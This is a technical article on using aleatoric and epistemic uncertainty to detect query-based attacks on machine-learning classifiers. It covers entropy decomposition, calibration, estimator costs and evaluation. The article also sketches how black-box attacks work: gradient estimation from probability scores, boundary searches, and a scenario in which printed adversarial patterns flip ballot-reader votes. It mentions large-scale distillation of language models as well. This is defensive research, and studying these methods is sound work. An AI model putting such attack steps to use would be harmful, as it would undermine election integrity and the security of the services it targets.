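# Predictive uncertainty as a defence against adversarial queries: aleatoric and epistemic signals

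## Attacks through queries and the two kinds of uncertainty

A query-based attack on a machine-learning model uses only the model's answers to inputs the attacker chooses, without access to its code or parameters. These answers can be enough to find inputs that the model gets wrong, train a copy of the model, or work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

One family of defences uses predictive uncertainty, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, which the model's owner computes while answering each query. The owner hopes that attack queries fall where ordinary inputs seldom do, and that uncertainty is higher there. This depends on the attack and on which of two kinds of uncertainty the owner measures, since an attack can raise one without changing the other. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes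 from gaps in what the model has learned.

### A classifier behind an interface

The standard setting is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, running on its owner's servers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer predictions through an interface, typically for a fee per query, without showing customers the model's architecture or parameters. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "query access" for the ability to submit inputs and receive labels or confidences.

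Inside the classifier, the last layer produces one raw number per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Probabilities are always positive and sum to one. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence in the input. An input lies on the decision boundary when its two most probable classes tie. Its confidence is then at most one half, however many classes there are, because two equal probabilities cannot both exceed one half.

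The interface determines what an attacker gets back from each query. A score-based attack uses the output probabilities, while a decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. The output is most limited when the model has only two classes, as with the ballot readers in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026). These models classify each scanned ballot bubble as blank or filled. A decision-based attacker receives a single 0 or 1 per query, and a score-based attacker receives the probabilities of "blank" and "filled".

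The difference matters because probabilities move before labels do. Suppose an image classifier returns 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog". The attacker alters a few pixels, asks again and gets 0.88 and 0.12. The label is still "cat", but the attacker now has a direction in which to push. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the quantity that score-based attacks commonly drive down: the margin f(x), the probability of the top class minus that of the runner-up. In the example it fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Some attacks estimate the slope of f around the current input x. They draw m random directions u₁, …, uₘ, move a small distance μ along each, and average what happens:

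g = (1/m) Σₖ [(f(x + μuₖ) − f(x)) / μ] uₖ

Then they take a step against g and repeat the process. Other attacks skip the estimate and try random changes, keeping each one only if it lowers the margin. Square Attack, a common benchmark, does this by changing square patches of the image.

A decision-based attacker would have received "cat" both times and learned almost nothing. Labels are informative only where they change, so a decision-based attack has to find the decision boundary and keep querying near it. It usually starts from a heavily distorted input that already has the wrong label and moves back towards the original. The steps of this search matter for defences that monitor confidence.

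Each query costs money and gives the owner another chance to notice the attack, so researchers set a query budget, the maximum number of queries an attack may use. Javeri and colleagues describe score-based attacks as typically needing fewer queries and succeeding more often. Published query counts vary widely. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes decision-based attacks as sending many highly similar queries, often up to tens of thousands. The difference probably depends partly on which attacks each figure covers and how small the final change to the input has to be.

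### What attackers want

The best-studied aim is to find adversarial examples, inputs changed so slightly that a person would still classify them correctly while the model does not. The attacker starts from an input x that the model labels correctly and looks for an x′ that the model labels differently, keeping the distance between x and x′ below a set limit. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The distance can be the largest change to any single pixel, the overall size of the change, or the number of pixels changed, and an attack that fails under one limit may succeed under another.

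Acharya and colleagues describe how such an example could be used in an election. An attacker who can query the ballot reader and controls a compromised printer adds an imperceptible pattern to the empty bubble beside a favoured candidate. If the voter leaves the race blank, the reader registers a vote for that candidate. If the voter chooses the opponent, the reader detects two filled bubbles and the ballot may be discarded. The fraud happens on paper after the queries, where the interface's owner cannot see it, so a defence at the interface has to work while the attacker is still querying the reader.

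In model extraction, the attacker instead aims to copy a model by querying it and training a substitute on the resulting input–output pairs. The substitute's fidelity is the degree to which it matches the original. NIST notes that researchers have shown exact recovery to be impossible, but a copy that performs about as well is often all the attacker needs. Extraction also enables other attacks, because anyone with a good copy can study its internals and use it to craft adversarial examples without paying for queries or being observed.

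Copying through queries already happens on a large scale, against language models rather than image classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers do it legitimately with their own models. Seven months later, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which lists six companies and several US models, including variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok.

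In membership inference, the attacker tries only to learn whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The simplest version works because training lowers the model's loss on the training records. For a classifier, the loss is usually −log of the probability it gives to the correct class, so low loss means high confidence in the right answer. The attacker submits the record, computes the loss from the returned probabilities, and guesses "member" if the loss falls below a threshold such as the average training loss. Other versions need only the predicted labels. To the model's owner, this attack looks different from a search for adversarial examples, because the query may be an ordinary record and the model's excessive confidence is what reveals membership.

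### What the owner can observe

The owner sees every input in full and can read the model's probabilities even when the interface returns only a label. This gives the defence an advantage over decision-based attackers in particular. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Closing the Gap* that an attacker without access to scores will find it harder to avoid low-confidence regions. The owner can also run extra computations on a query before answering, such as passing the input through several networks and comparing the results.

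The model's owner does not know the true label of an incoming input, so no check can test directly whether the model got it wrong. The owner also does not know why a query was sent, and an odd photograph may come from an attacker or from a customer with a dirty lens.

An account's query history can help reveal an attack. Thousands of near-identical images from one account are suspicious, regardless of how uncertain the model is about any of them. But an attacker can spread the queries across many accounts. The campaigns in the agencies' advisory ran through several cloud providers, resellers that obscured who the user was, and proxy services, deliberately avoiding any single point of detection. NIST lists query limits and the detection of suspicious queries among the measures against extraction, but warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around them. The model's owner can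 compute an uncertainty score from a single query, without first deciding which accounts belong together. But the score leaves out what the query history would add, so the two approaches complement each other.

### Measuring whether a defence works

Evaluating a defence that changes the model's answers requires two accuracy figures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack fails within its limits. The two can differ widely. One of the ballot readers, a transformer-based image model with about 57 million parameters, classified 99.6% of validation images correctly. Acharya and colleagues then attacked it, changing no pixel by more than 16 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Two decision-based attacks reduced its accuracy to 49.4% and 49.8%, and the score-based Square Attack reduced it to 50.0%.

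Hiding the probabilities did not protect this model, since attackers who saw only labels did as well as the one who saw scores, despite the usual ranking. The result also depends on the limits placed on the attack. Against the same model, another score-based attack that could change only one pixel never succeeded, and neither did a decision-based attack limited by the overall size of the change. A robust accuracy figure therefore means very little unless it is reported with the attack, its limit and its query budget. The strictest test uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. NIST recommends this test because many past defences held only against attackers who did not know about them.

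Improving robust accuracy often lowers clean accuracy. A common defence adds random noise to every input, which blurs the feedback an attacker relies on. Zimmer and colleagues report that, at one noise setting on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, this raised robust accuracy against a strong decision-based attack by almost 13% but lowered clean accuracy by almost 30%. Most customers would find that loss unacceptable. A signal that identified the attack queries would let the owner add noise only to them.

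Defences that work as detectors are evaluated with different metrics. A detector gives each query a score, here some measure of uncertainty, and flags the query if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attack queries that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary queries that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector scores a random attack query above a random ordinary one. It is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect detector.

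AUC is convenient for comparing signals but a rather poor guide to whether a service's owner should deploy one. It averages over every threshold, including those with false positive rates that no service could tolerate, and it doesn't account for how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, of which 1,000 belong to an attack. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 900 of them but also flags 9,990 innocent queries, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. This problem is partly offset because an attacker needs many queries to succeed, so the defence need not catch every one.

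NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing page detector that sent inputs it was uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. The uncertainty flag therefore brought real evasion attempts to analysts, along with many other hard cases. The attackers used only cropping, masking and blurring, not optimisation. The true positive rate can't be calculated because the figures don't include attempts that passed with high confidence and never reached an analyst.

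### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili would give fifty-fifty odds for both. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because a dictionary would remove it (*kichwa* means "head"), while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, because no amount of study would improve the forecast.

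They also borrow an example from Kull and Flach about a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% but be quite unsure of that figure because there is too little data. The probability is separate from how much one can trust it, and a single number expresses only the probability.

If a voter half filled a bubble on a ballot and then seems to have abandoned it, the mark is ambiguous, and people counting by hand would disagree about it too. Uncertainty from this kind of ambiguity is aleatoric, also called data uncertainty. A coffee stain across the bubble may be obvious to any person but unlike everything in the training images. A model's uncertainty about the stain is epistemic, and training on a few hundred labelled stains would remove most of it. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution inputs, and epistemic uncertainty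 ought to be high for them.

The textbook test for telling aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is whether more information would reduce it, but the answer can depend on which features are measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when described by one feature and separate completely when a second is added, so the "irreducible" ambiguity disappears. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

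Most of the literature ties "aleatoric" to randomness and "epistemic" to the state of knowledge, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers use the terms. Some papers reverse them, so a paper's definitions matter more than its labels. For example, *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* (Ogonna, Adeniran and Adeyemo, 2024) swaps the terms in one introductory sentence and then defines both in the standard way. "Model uncertainty" is often a synonym for epistemic uncertainty, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it more narrowly, for doubt about the right *type* of model, and count doubt about the fitted parameters separately.

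The owner of a prediction service can refuse to answer a query, delay, return less detail or switch on a resource-intensive defence. Each of these annoys honest customers whose inputs are merely ambiguous, so it helps the owner to know the source of the model's uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often say the source doesn't matter if the model has to answer anyway, because someone forced to choose between two options needs only the overall probabilities. That argument is fair, but it assumes a forced choice, which the owner doesn't face.

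### Splitting the entropy

Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty takes more than one network. In the Bayesian view, many sets of parameters are plausible given the training data, and a set of sampled networks represents that range. The owner can obtain these samples by training several networks from different random starting points, or by using Monte Carlo dropout, which means running one network several times with randomly disabled units. The sampled networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, but can differ elsewhere.

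The measuring unit is entropy. For a prediction p over classes c,

H[p] = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal, which makes 1 bit for two classes. With two classes, entropy and confidence carry the same information, since either determines the other. With more they can part company. A prediction that gives 0.5 to each of two classes has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit; one that gives 0.5 to a single class and 0.05 to each of ten others has the same confidence and an entropy of about 2.7 bits.

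Now take T sampled networks with predictions p₁, …, p_T for the same input, and let p̄ be their average. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, set out the decomposition that most later work uses:

H[p̄] = (1/T) Σₜ H[pₜ] + I

The left side is the predictive entropy, which measures total uncertainty. The sum on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the networks' own entropies, which is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. In practice, one computes the two entropies and subtracts the expected entropy from the predictive entropy to get I.

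Mutual information here is the amount one would expect to learn about the parameters from the true label of this input. If every network gives heads and tails equal probability for a coin toss, the outcome is no evidence for one network over another. But if half the networks confidently predict heads and the other half tails, the outcome is strong evidence against half of them.

Three small cases show how the parts behave. There are two classes and four sampled networks.

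| Predictions of the four networks | Average | Predictive entropy (total) | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two (0.99, 0.01), two (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All four (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The entropy of the distribution (0.99, 0.01) is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.644, or about 0.08 bits.

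In the top row, the networks agree that the two classes are about equally likely. Smith and Gal's example is a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. In the middle row, each network is nearly certain but they contradict one another, which is the pattern one hopes to see for an input far from the training data. The averaged prediction has the same confidence and entropy in both rows, so a defence that uses only the average cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. A defence that uses only one of the four networks does worse on the middle row. It gets a confidence of 0.99 and an entropy of 0.08 bits, exactly as in the bottom row, and accepts the query.

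Most ordinary inputs look like the bottom row. So does an adversarial example that fools all four networks in the same way, and none of the three quantities can then be used to detect it. Individual networks can be both wrong and confident. For example, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with probabilities of 83% and 88%.

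The decomposition also contains an inequality that constrains every detector built on it. Entropies are never negative, so the expected entropy is at least zero, and therefore

I ≤ H[p̄]

Mutual information, the epistemic signal, can never exceed predictive entropy. If the averaged prediction for two classes is (0.99, 0.01), mutual information is at most 0.08 bits, whatever the individual networks predict. Smith and Gal point out that attacks that raise the probability of a wrong class, or lower that of the right class, tend to reduce predictive entropy as a side effect, and when entropy is low, mutual information must be low too. An attack that makes the averaged model confident in a wrong answer therefore also keeps mutual information low, even if it wasn't designed to.

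High mutual information implies high predictive entropy, but high predictive entropy can come from ambiguity, disagreement, or both. At the decision boundary of the averaged model, no class has more than half the probability, so the predictive entropy is at least 1 bit, and that entropy can be anything from all ambiguity to nearly all disagreement. Attack queries near the boundary are therefore sure to raise the total, but experiments are needed to determine which component they raise.

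The calculations so far assumed several networks. With a single deterministic network, which always gives the same output for the same input, the average prediction is that network's own prediction. Its expected entropy therefore equals its predictive entropy, and its mutual information is zero for the coffee stain and the cleanest ballot alike. This zero results from using only one network, so it isn't evidence that the model has learned enough about the input. Single networks can provide other epistemic signals, such as the distance of an input's internal features from those of the training data, but this formula doesn't measure them. Sampling multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Gillis and Trappenberg estimate that an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout needs roughly one full pass per sample.

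Many defences against query-based attacks use a single network and check for low confidence, without classing it as aleatoric or epistemic. The decomposition assigns all of a single network's uncertainty to the aleatoric term. Some of that uncertainty may still come from sparse training data that happened to leave the predicted probabilities nearly even, but one set of probabilities isn't enough to tell how much.

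## Estimating aleatoric uncertainty while answering a query

A classifier already computes class probabilities to choose a label, so the model's owner can estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the confidence or the entropy without running the network again. Other estimators need several runs of the network, or a network with extra outputs and its own training procedure.

All the estimators target an input's aleatoric uncertainty, which is the entropy of its true class probabilities. If a thousand careful counters each judged whether a scanned ballot bubble was filled, the shares answering yes and no would be those probabilities. A service answering a live query can't poll counters, so it has to estimate the shares, and each estimator makes different errors.

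### Confidence, margin and entropy of one network

This estimator needs one forward pass and no retraining. The owner computes the confidence, the margin or the entropy from the network's probabilities.

Training pushes these probabilities towards the target. If the true class probabilities for an input are π and the network outputs q, the expected log loss on that input is

−Σ π(c) log₂ q(c) = H[π] + KL(π ‖ q)

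KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals π and positive otherwise. Expected log loss is therefore lowest only when the network outputs the true class probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) builds on this standard result. If a network reached that minimum on every input, the entropy of its output would equal the aleatoric uncertainty.

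The entropy of a real network's prediction can be higher or lower than the aleatoric uncertainty. Counters have no doubt that an empty bubble with a coffee stain is blank, so its aleatoric uncertainty is zero. A network that has never seen a stain might give "filled" a probability of 0.6, which is 0.97 bits of entropy, all of it epistemic. A half-filled bubble that splits the counters evenly has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, but an overconfident network that gives "filled" a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of only 0.29 bits.

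The same gap explains why low confidence can reveal an attack. Late in a search for an adversarial example, the query might be a photograph of a cat with changes too small for a person to notice. Anyone would label it "cat", so its true aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero. But the query lies near the decision boundary, so the network's entropy is about 1 bit or more. Low confidence flags this query because the network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is wrong. A defence that used a perfect estimate would accept the query as a clear picture of a cat.

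Modern networks also tend to be overconfident on ordinary inputs. Guo and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an error of 16.5%, while an old five-layer design had 4.9%. They suggest this happens because a large network can classify nearly all its training images correctly and then keep lowering the training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

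Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number T before the softmax:

q = softmax(z / T)

The owner picks the T that minimises log loss on a validation set of labelled data kept out of training. With logits of 2 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing the logits by T = 2 changes these to 0.73 and 0.27. On CIFAR-100, this method cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. The predicted labels stay the same, and fitting T takes a fraction of a second. Nine years later, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls this method the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a network after training.

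Temperature scaling helps a detector less than these figures suggest. With two classes, it keeps all inputs in the same order of confidence, so a threshold of 0.88 before scaling with T = 2 flags the same queries as a threshold of 0.73 afterwards, and the detector's AUC doesn't change. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose that, with 21 classes, one input has two classes nearly tied, with a logit gap of 0.1 and negligible probability on the rest, while another has a single class whose logit is 4 higher than each of the other twenty. Their confidences are 0.52 and 0.73 at T = 1, but 0.51 and 0.27 at T = 2, so the second input now has the lower confidence. Scaling doesn't move the decision boundary, because tied classes stay tied at every temperature.

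A calibrated network's predicted probabilities may still be far from the true ones. Suppose it gives 0.8 to the predicted class on a large group of inputs, and the true probability is 1 for half of them and 0.6 for the other half. The network is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on this group. Its predictive entropy is 0.72 bits for every input, but the aleatoric uncertainty is zero for the first half and 0.97 bits for the second. Guo and colleagues also assume that validation and test data come from the same distribution, but an attacker's queries need not follow it.

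### Expected entropy over sampled networks

Computing expected entropy, the aleatoric term of the entropy decomposition, takes one forward pass through each of the T sampled networks. An ensemble also requires T training runs, but Monte Carlo dropout can reuse a network already trained with dropout.

Expected entropy leaves out ignorance that shows up as disagreement between networks, but averaging can't remove an error that all the networks share. If every network gives the coffee stain a 0.6 probability of being "filled", the expected entropy is 0.97 bits, the same as with a single network.

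In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) define irreducible uncertainty as the entropy that the model's prediction would have after training on unlimited data. Expected entropy estimates this quantity. It minimises expected squared error under the model's own beliefs and some assumptions about the data, but those beliefs can be badly wrong when data are scarce. They cite two earlier sets of experiments on small samples in which assuming no irreducible uncertainty would have been more accurate than using expected entropy.

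A variant replaces entropy with variance and treats each class separately. If pₜ is network t's probability for the class, the aleatoric part is the average of pₜ(1 − pₜ) and the epistemic part is the variance of pₜ across networks. If two networks give 0.99 and two give 0.01, the aleatoric part is about 0.01 and the epistemic part is about 0.24. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version because mutual information, the entropy-based epistemic measure, lacks several desirable properties.

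### A noise output learned in training

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, had the network estimate the noise itself. For each input x it outputs the usual logits f(x) and also a standard deviation σ(x) for each logit. The owner draws random noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_T from a standard normal distribution and averages the resulting predictions:

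p(x) = (1/T) Σₜ softmax(f(x) + σ(x)εₜ)

The entropy of this average is the aleatoric estimate. The forward pass, which takes most of the computation, runs once. Only the last step repeats, and Kendall and Gal found the added computation negligible. An existing classifier has no σ output, so it must be retrained.

The model learns σ, the scale of the noise on its logits, without needing noise labels. With logits of 2 and 0 and no noise, an example labelled with the less probable class has a loss of −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. With σ = 2 on both logits, the averaged probabilities become roughly 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss falls to about 1.3. If the label is the more probable class, the same noise raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31. Training therefore increases σ where labels often contradict the prediction and keeps it small elsewhere. For this input, the noise has the same effect as a temperature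 of 2, but σ can vary between inputs. In later designs, such as those in *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (2023), the noise can be correlated across classes.

Labels can contradict a prediction because they are noisy or because the prediction is bad, and σ increases in both cases. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) derived this for regression, where the model predicts a number, in *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. At the optimum, the learned variance equals the true noise variance plus the average squared error of the model's mean prediction. If the true noise variance is 1 and the model is off by 2 everywhere, the network learns a variance of 5. Their correction removes only part of the excess. The derivation doesn't carry over directly to logits, but there too the model can lower its training loss by raising σ where its predictions are wrong.

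Kendall and Gal concluded that epistemic uncertainty increases on inputs unlike the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty does not. Their results for estimating distances from single images supported this. When a model trained on one dataset was tested on unrelated indoor scenes, its average aleatoric variance went from 0.49 to 0.46. Their classification results fit less well. When they trained a model to label the pixels of road scenes and tested it on indoor scenes, its aleatoric entropy more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26, while its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold. Epistemic uncertainty was the more sensitive signal, but an owner still can't treat a rise in aleatoric uncertainty as proof of ambiguity.

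### Averaging over perturbed copies of the input

The owner can also perturb the input and leave the network alone. For an image this might mean K copies with small shifts, crops or added noise, and for text it might mean masking some words, as the adversarial-text detector ADDMU does. If x₁, …, x_K are the copies, the estimate is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

H[(1/K) Σₖ p(xₖ)]

This takes K forward passes and no retraining, so it works with any existing classifier.

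The method measures how easily the prediction changes under the chosen perturbations. An image may get a confidence of 0.95 and still lie so close to the decision boundary that a third of its perturbed copies fall on the other side. Averaging the predictions for these copies reveals this sensitivity, which the single prediction does not show. This is useful to an owner looking for adversarial examples, which often lie just past a boundary. But the measure has little to do with whether people would disagree about the label, and it depends on the perturbations used. Shifts of one pixel and shifts of ten can give quite different results for the same query.

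Ayhan and Berens proposed the method in 2018 as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues list that paper among those that do not clearly distinguish a model's predictions from the process that generates the data.

### Dirichlet outputs

Evidential networks give both kinds of uncertainty in one forward pass. In place of probabilities, the network outputs a positive number αᶜ for each class c. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of the α's, the average prediction for class c is αᶜ/S, and a larger S concentrates the distribution more tightly around that average. The expected entropy in bits has a closed form:

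(1/ln 2) Σᶜ (αᶜ/S) [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(αᶜ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, available in any numerical library. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average prediction gives the mutual information. No sampling is necessary, though the owner has to train the network with a special loss.

For example, α = (50, 50) represents plenty of evidence that two classes are equally likely. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.99 is aleatoric and 0.01 epistemic. In the usual convention, α = (1, 1) means no evidence, and every pair of probabilities is equally plausible. The total is again 1 bit, but 0.72 is aleatoric and only 0.28 epistemic.

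That is an odd result for complete ignorance. Four confident networks that split two against two have 0.92 bits of mutual information, over three times as much as under complete ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach* lists the failure to be largest under complete ignorance among the rules that mutual information breaks. Switching to variance doesn't help in this example, since the aleatoric part is still twice the epistemic part (0.17 against 0.08).

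S is also hard to learn in training. Each example has one label, and two Dirichlet distributions with the same average predict that label equally well, so the labels give little information about how large S should be. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not reward a network for representing this second layer of uncertainty faithfully. S may still be useful. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods and found that two evidential ones were considerably better than the rest at predicting which of their own answers were wrong. Both also classified less accurately, which cancelled the advantage when the test let models abstain.

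### What an owner can afford in real time

| Estimator | Forward passes per query | Training | What raises the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, margin or entropy | 1 | None; a validation set for temperature scaling | Closeness to the network's decision boundary, for any reason |
| Expected entropy | T | T networks, or one with dropout | Uncertainty within the individual networks |
| Learned noise | 1, plus cheap sampling of logits | New output and loss | Labels in training that contradicted the prediction |
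| Perturbed copies | K | None | Predictions that change under the chosen perturbations |
| Dirichlet outputs | 1 | New output and loss | An even average prediction; the training loss affects the split |

Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA Titan X graphics card. Taking fifty dropout samples often made it fifty times slower, or 7.5 seconds per answer. Current hardware is much faster, but the ratio remains and applies to every query, including the attacker's. An attack of 1,000 queries would require 50,000 forward passes. Networks with dropout only in their last few layers need less computation, because the owner can compute the earlier layers once and sample the rest. Mucsányi and colleagues also tested a "shallow ensemble", in which several output layers share one main network.

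More computation hardly improves the aleatoric estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues used a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in which several people had labelled each image. They took the entropy of those labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty and compared it with each method's estimate by rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Almost all methods scored between 0.37 and 0.46, whether they used one network or many. The clear exception was a detector based on the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training data. It scored about zero, but it isn't meant to measure ambiguity. Ties in the human labels make a score of 1 impossible, and the highest achievable score is unknown.

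An owner who only wants an aleatoric signal therefore has little reason to run more than one pass. The reason to run several networks is to measure their disagreement. Running the others only when the first network is unsure would save money, but it would miss inputs on which the first is confidently wrong and the others would have disagreed.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

In practice, the standard formulas often give nearly the same signal for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although everything above assumes that the two can be told apart. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy decomposition to 12 methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Across ImageNet images, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

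Some correlation between the two signals is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the models have learned less about them. Using an alternative decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part at 0.45 at most, and they attribute the rest to the formulas. An owner who used both signals on ordinary traffic would mostly flag the same images twice. This might not hold for attack queries, because the attacker chooses them for their effect on the model.

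The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also moves when the owner changes the model. When a second feature separates two overlapping classes, epistemic uncertainty rises, according to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), because the same data now leave more of the feature space empty. For example, a ballot reader that scans in greyscale may be unable to tell a pale coffee stain from a faint pencil mark. If the owner switches to colour, the scans distinguish brown from grey, but the reader has seen few brown marks, so uncertainty that was aleatoric is now epistemic.

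The definitions conflict too. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that researchers use "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data and expected entropy, and that all three can differ from the uncertainty left after unlimited training. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, also finds that popular definitions contradict each other.

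Young proved that one such conflict exists. Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, while practitioners measure it by mutual information. Suppose all the training data come from place A, where every label is a fair coin toss. At another place, B, a hidden switch determines the label, and nothing at A depends on the switch. A query from B has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it mutual information, because anyone who knew the switch's setting would know the label. One example from B would remove this uncertainty, but more examples from A would not reduce it, however many were added.

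Young anticipates the objection that "reducible" always meant reducible by *some* data. Young answers that the definition then depends on which data one can collect, whereas people who use it in practice nearly always mean more of the same data. I find this answer convincing as far as definitions go.

For a prediction service, ordinary traffic resembles A and attack queries may resemble B. If customers never send anything like an attack query, retraining on more of their queries need not reduce the epistemic uncertainty about attacks, which would help a detector. However, an ensemble may not pick up that uncertainty. Young proves that under one kind of training, the networks' disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. Under another, the disagreement is randomness left over from the networks' starting parameters.

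Neither kind of uncertainty measures whether an input is out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs can confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish dogs from cats. It can also be uncertain about an ambiguous but ordinary photograph, which is then mistaken for an out-of-distribution input. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods do not fix this mismatch.

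Distances between internal features have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required features that tell dogs from cats. An adversarial example is not necessarily out-of-distribution, so a good score on unfamiliar photographs is weak evidence that a detector will catch attacks.

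Defenders of the distinction can accept much of this. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) grants that a coin toss becomes predictable once one knows the coin's full physical state, and concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model. The owner of a prediction service has such a model, with fixed features, so the objection about shifting boundaries matters less there than in philosophy.

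There is also some evidence that separate estimators can keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart where a single formula can't. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble for epistemic uncertainty and a separate learned output for ambiguity. The epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors and the aleatoric one did not. The aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement between people, but only on datasets whose labels recorded it, and few owners have such labels. Mucsányi and colleagues paired their feature-distance detector with the entropy of an ordinary network and found a rank correlation of just 0.15 between the two.

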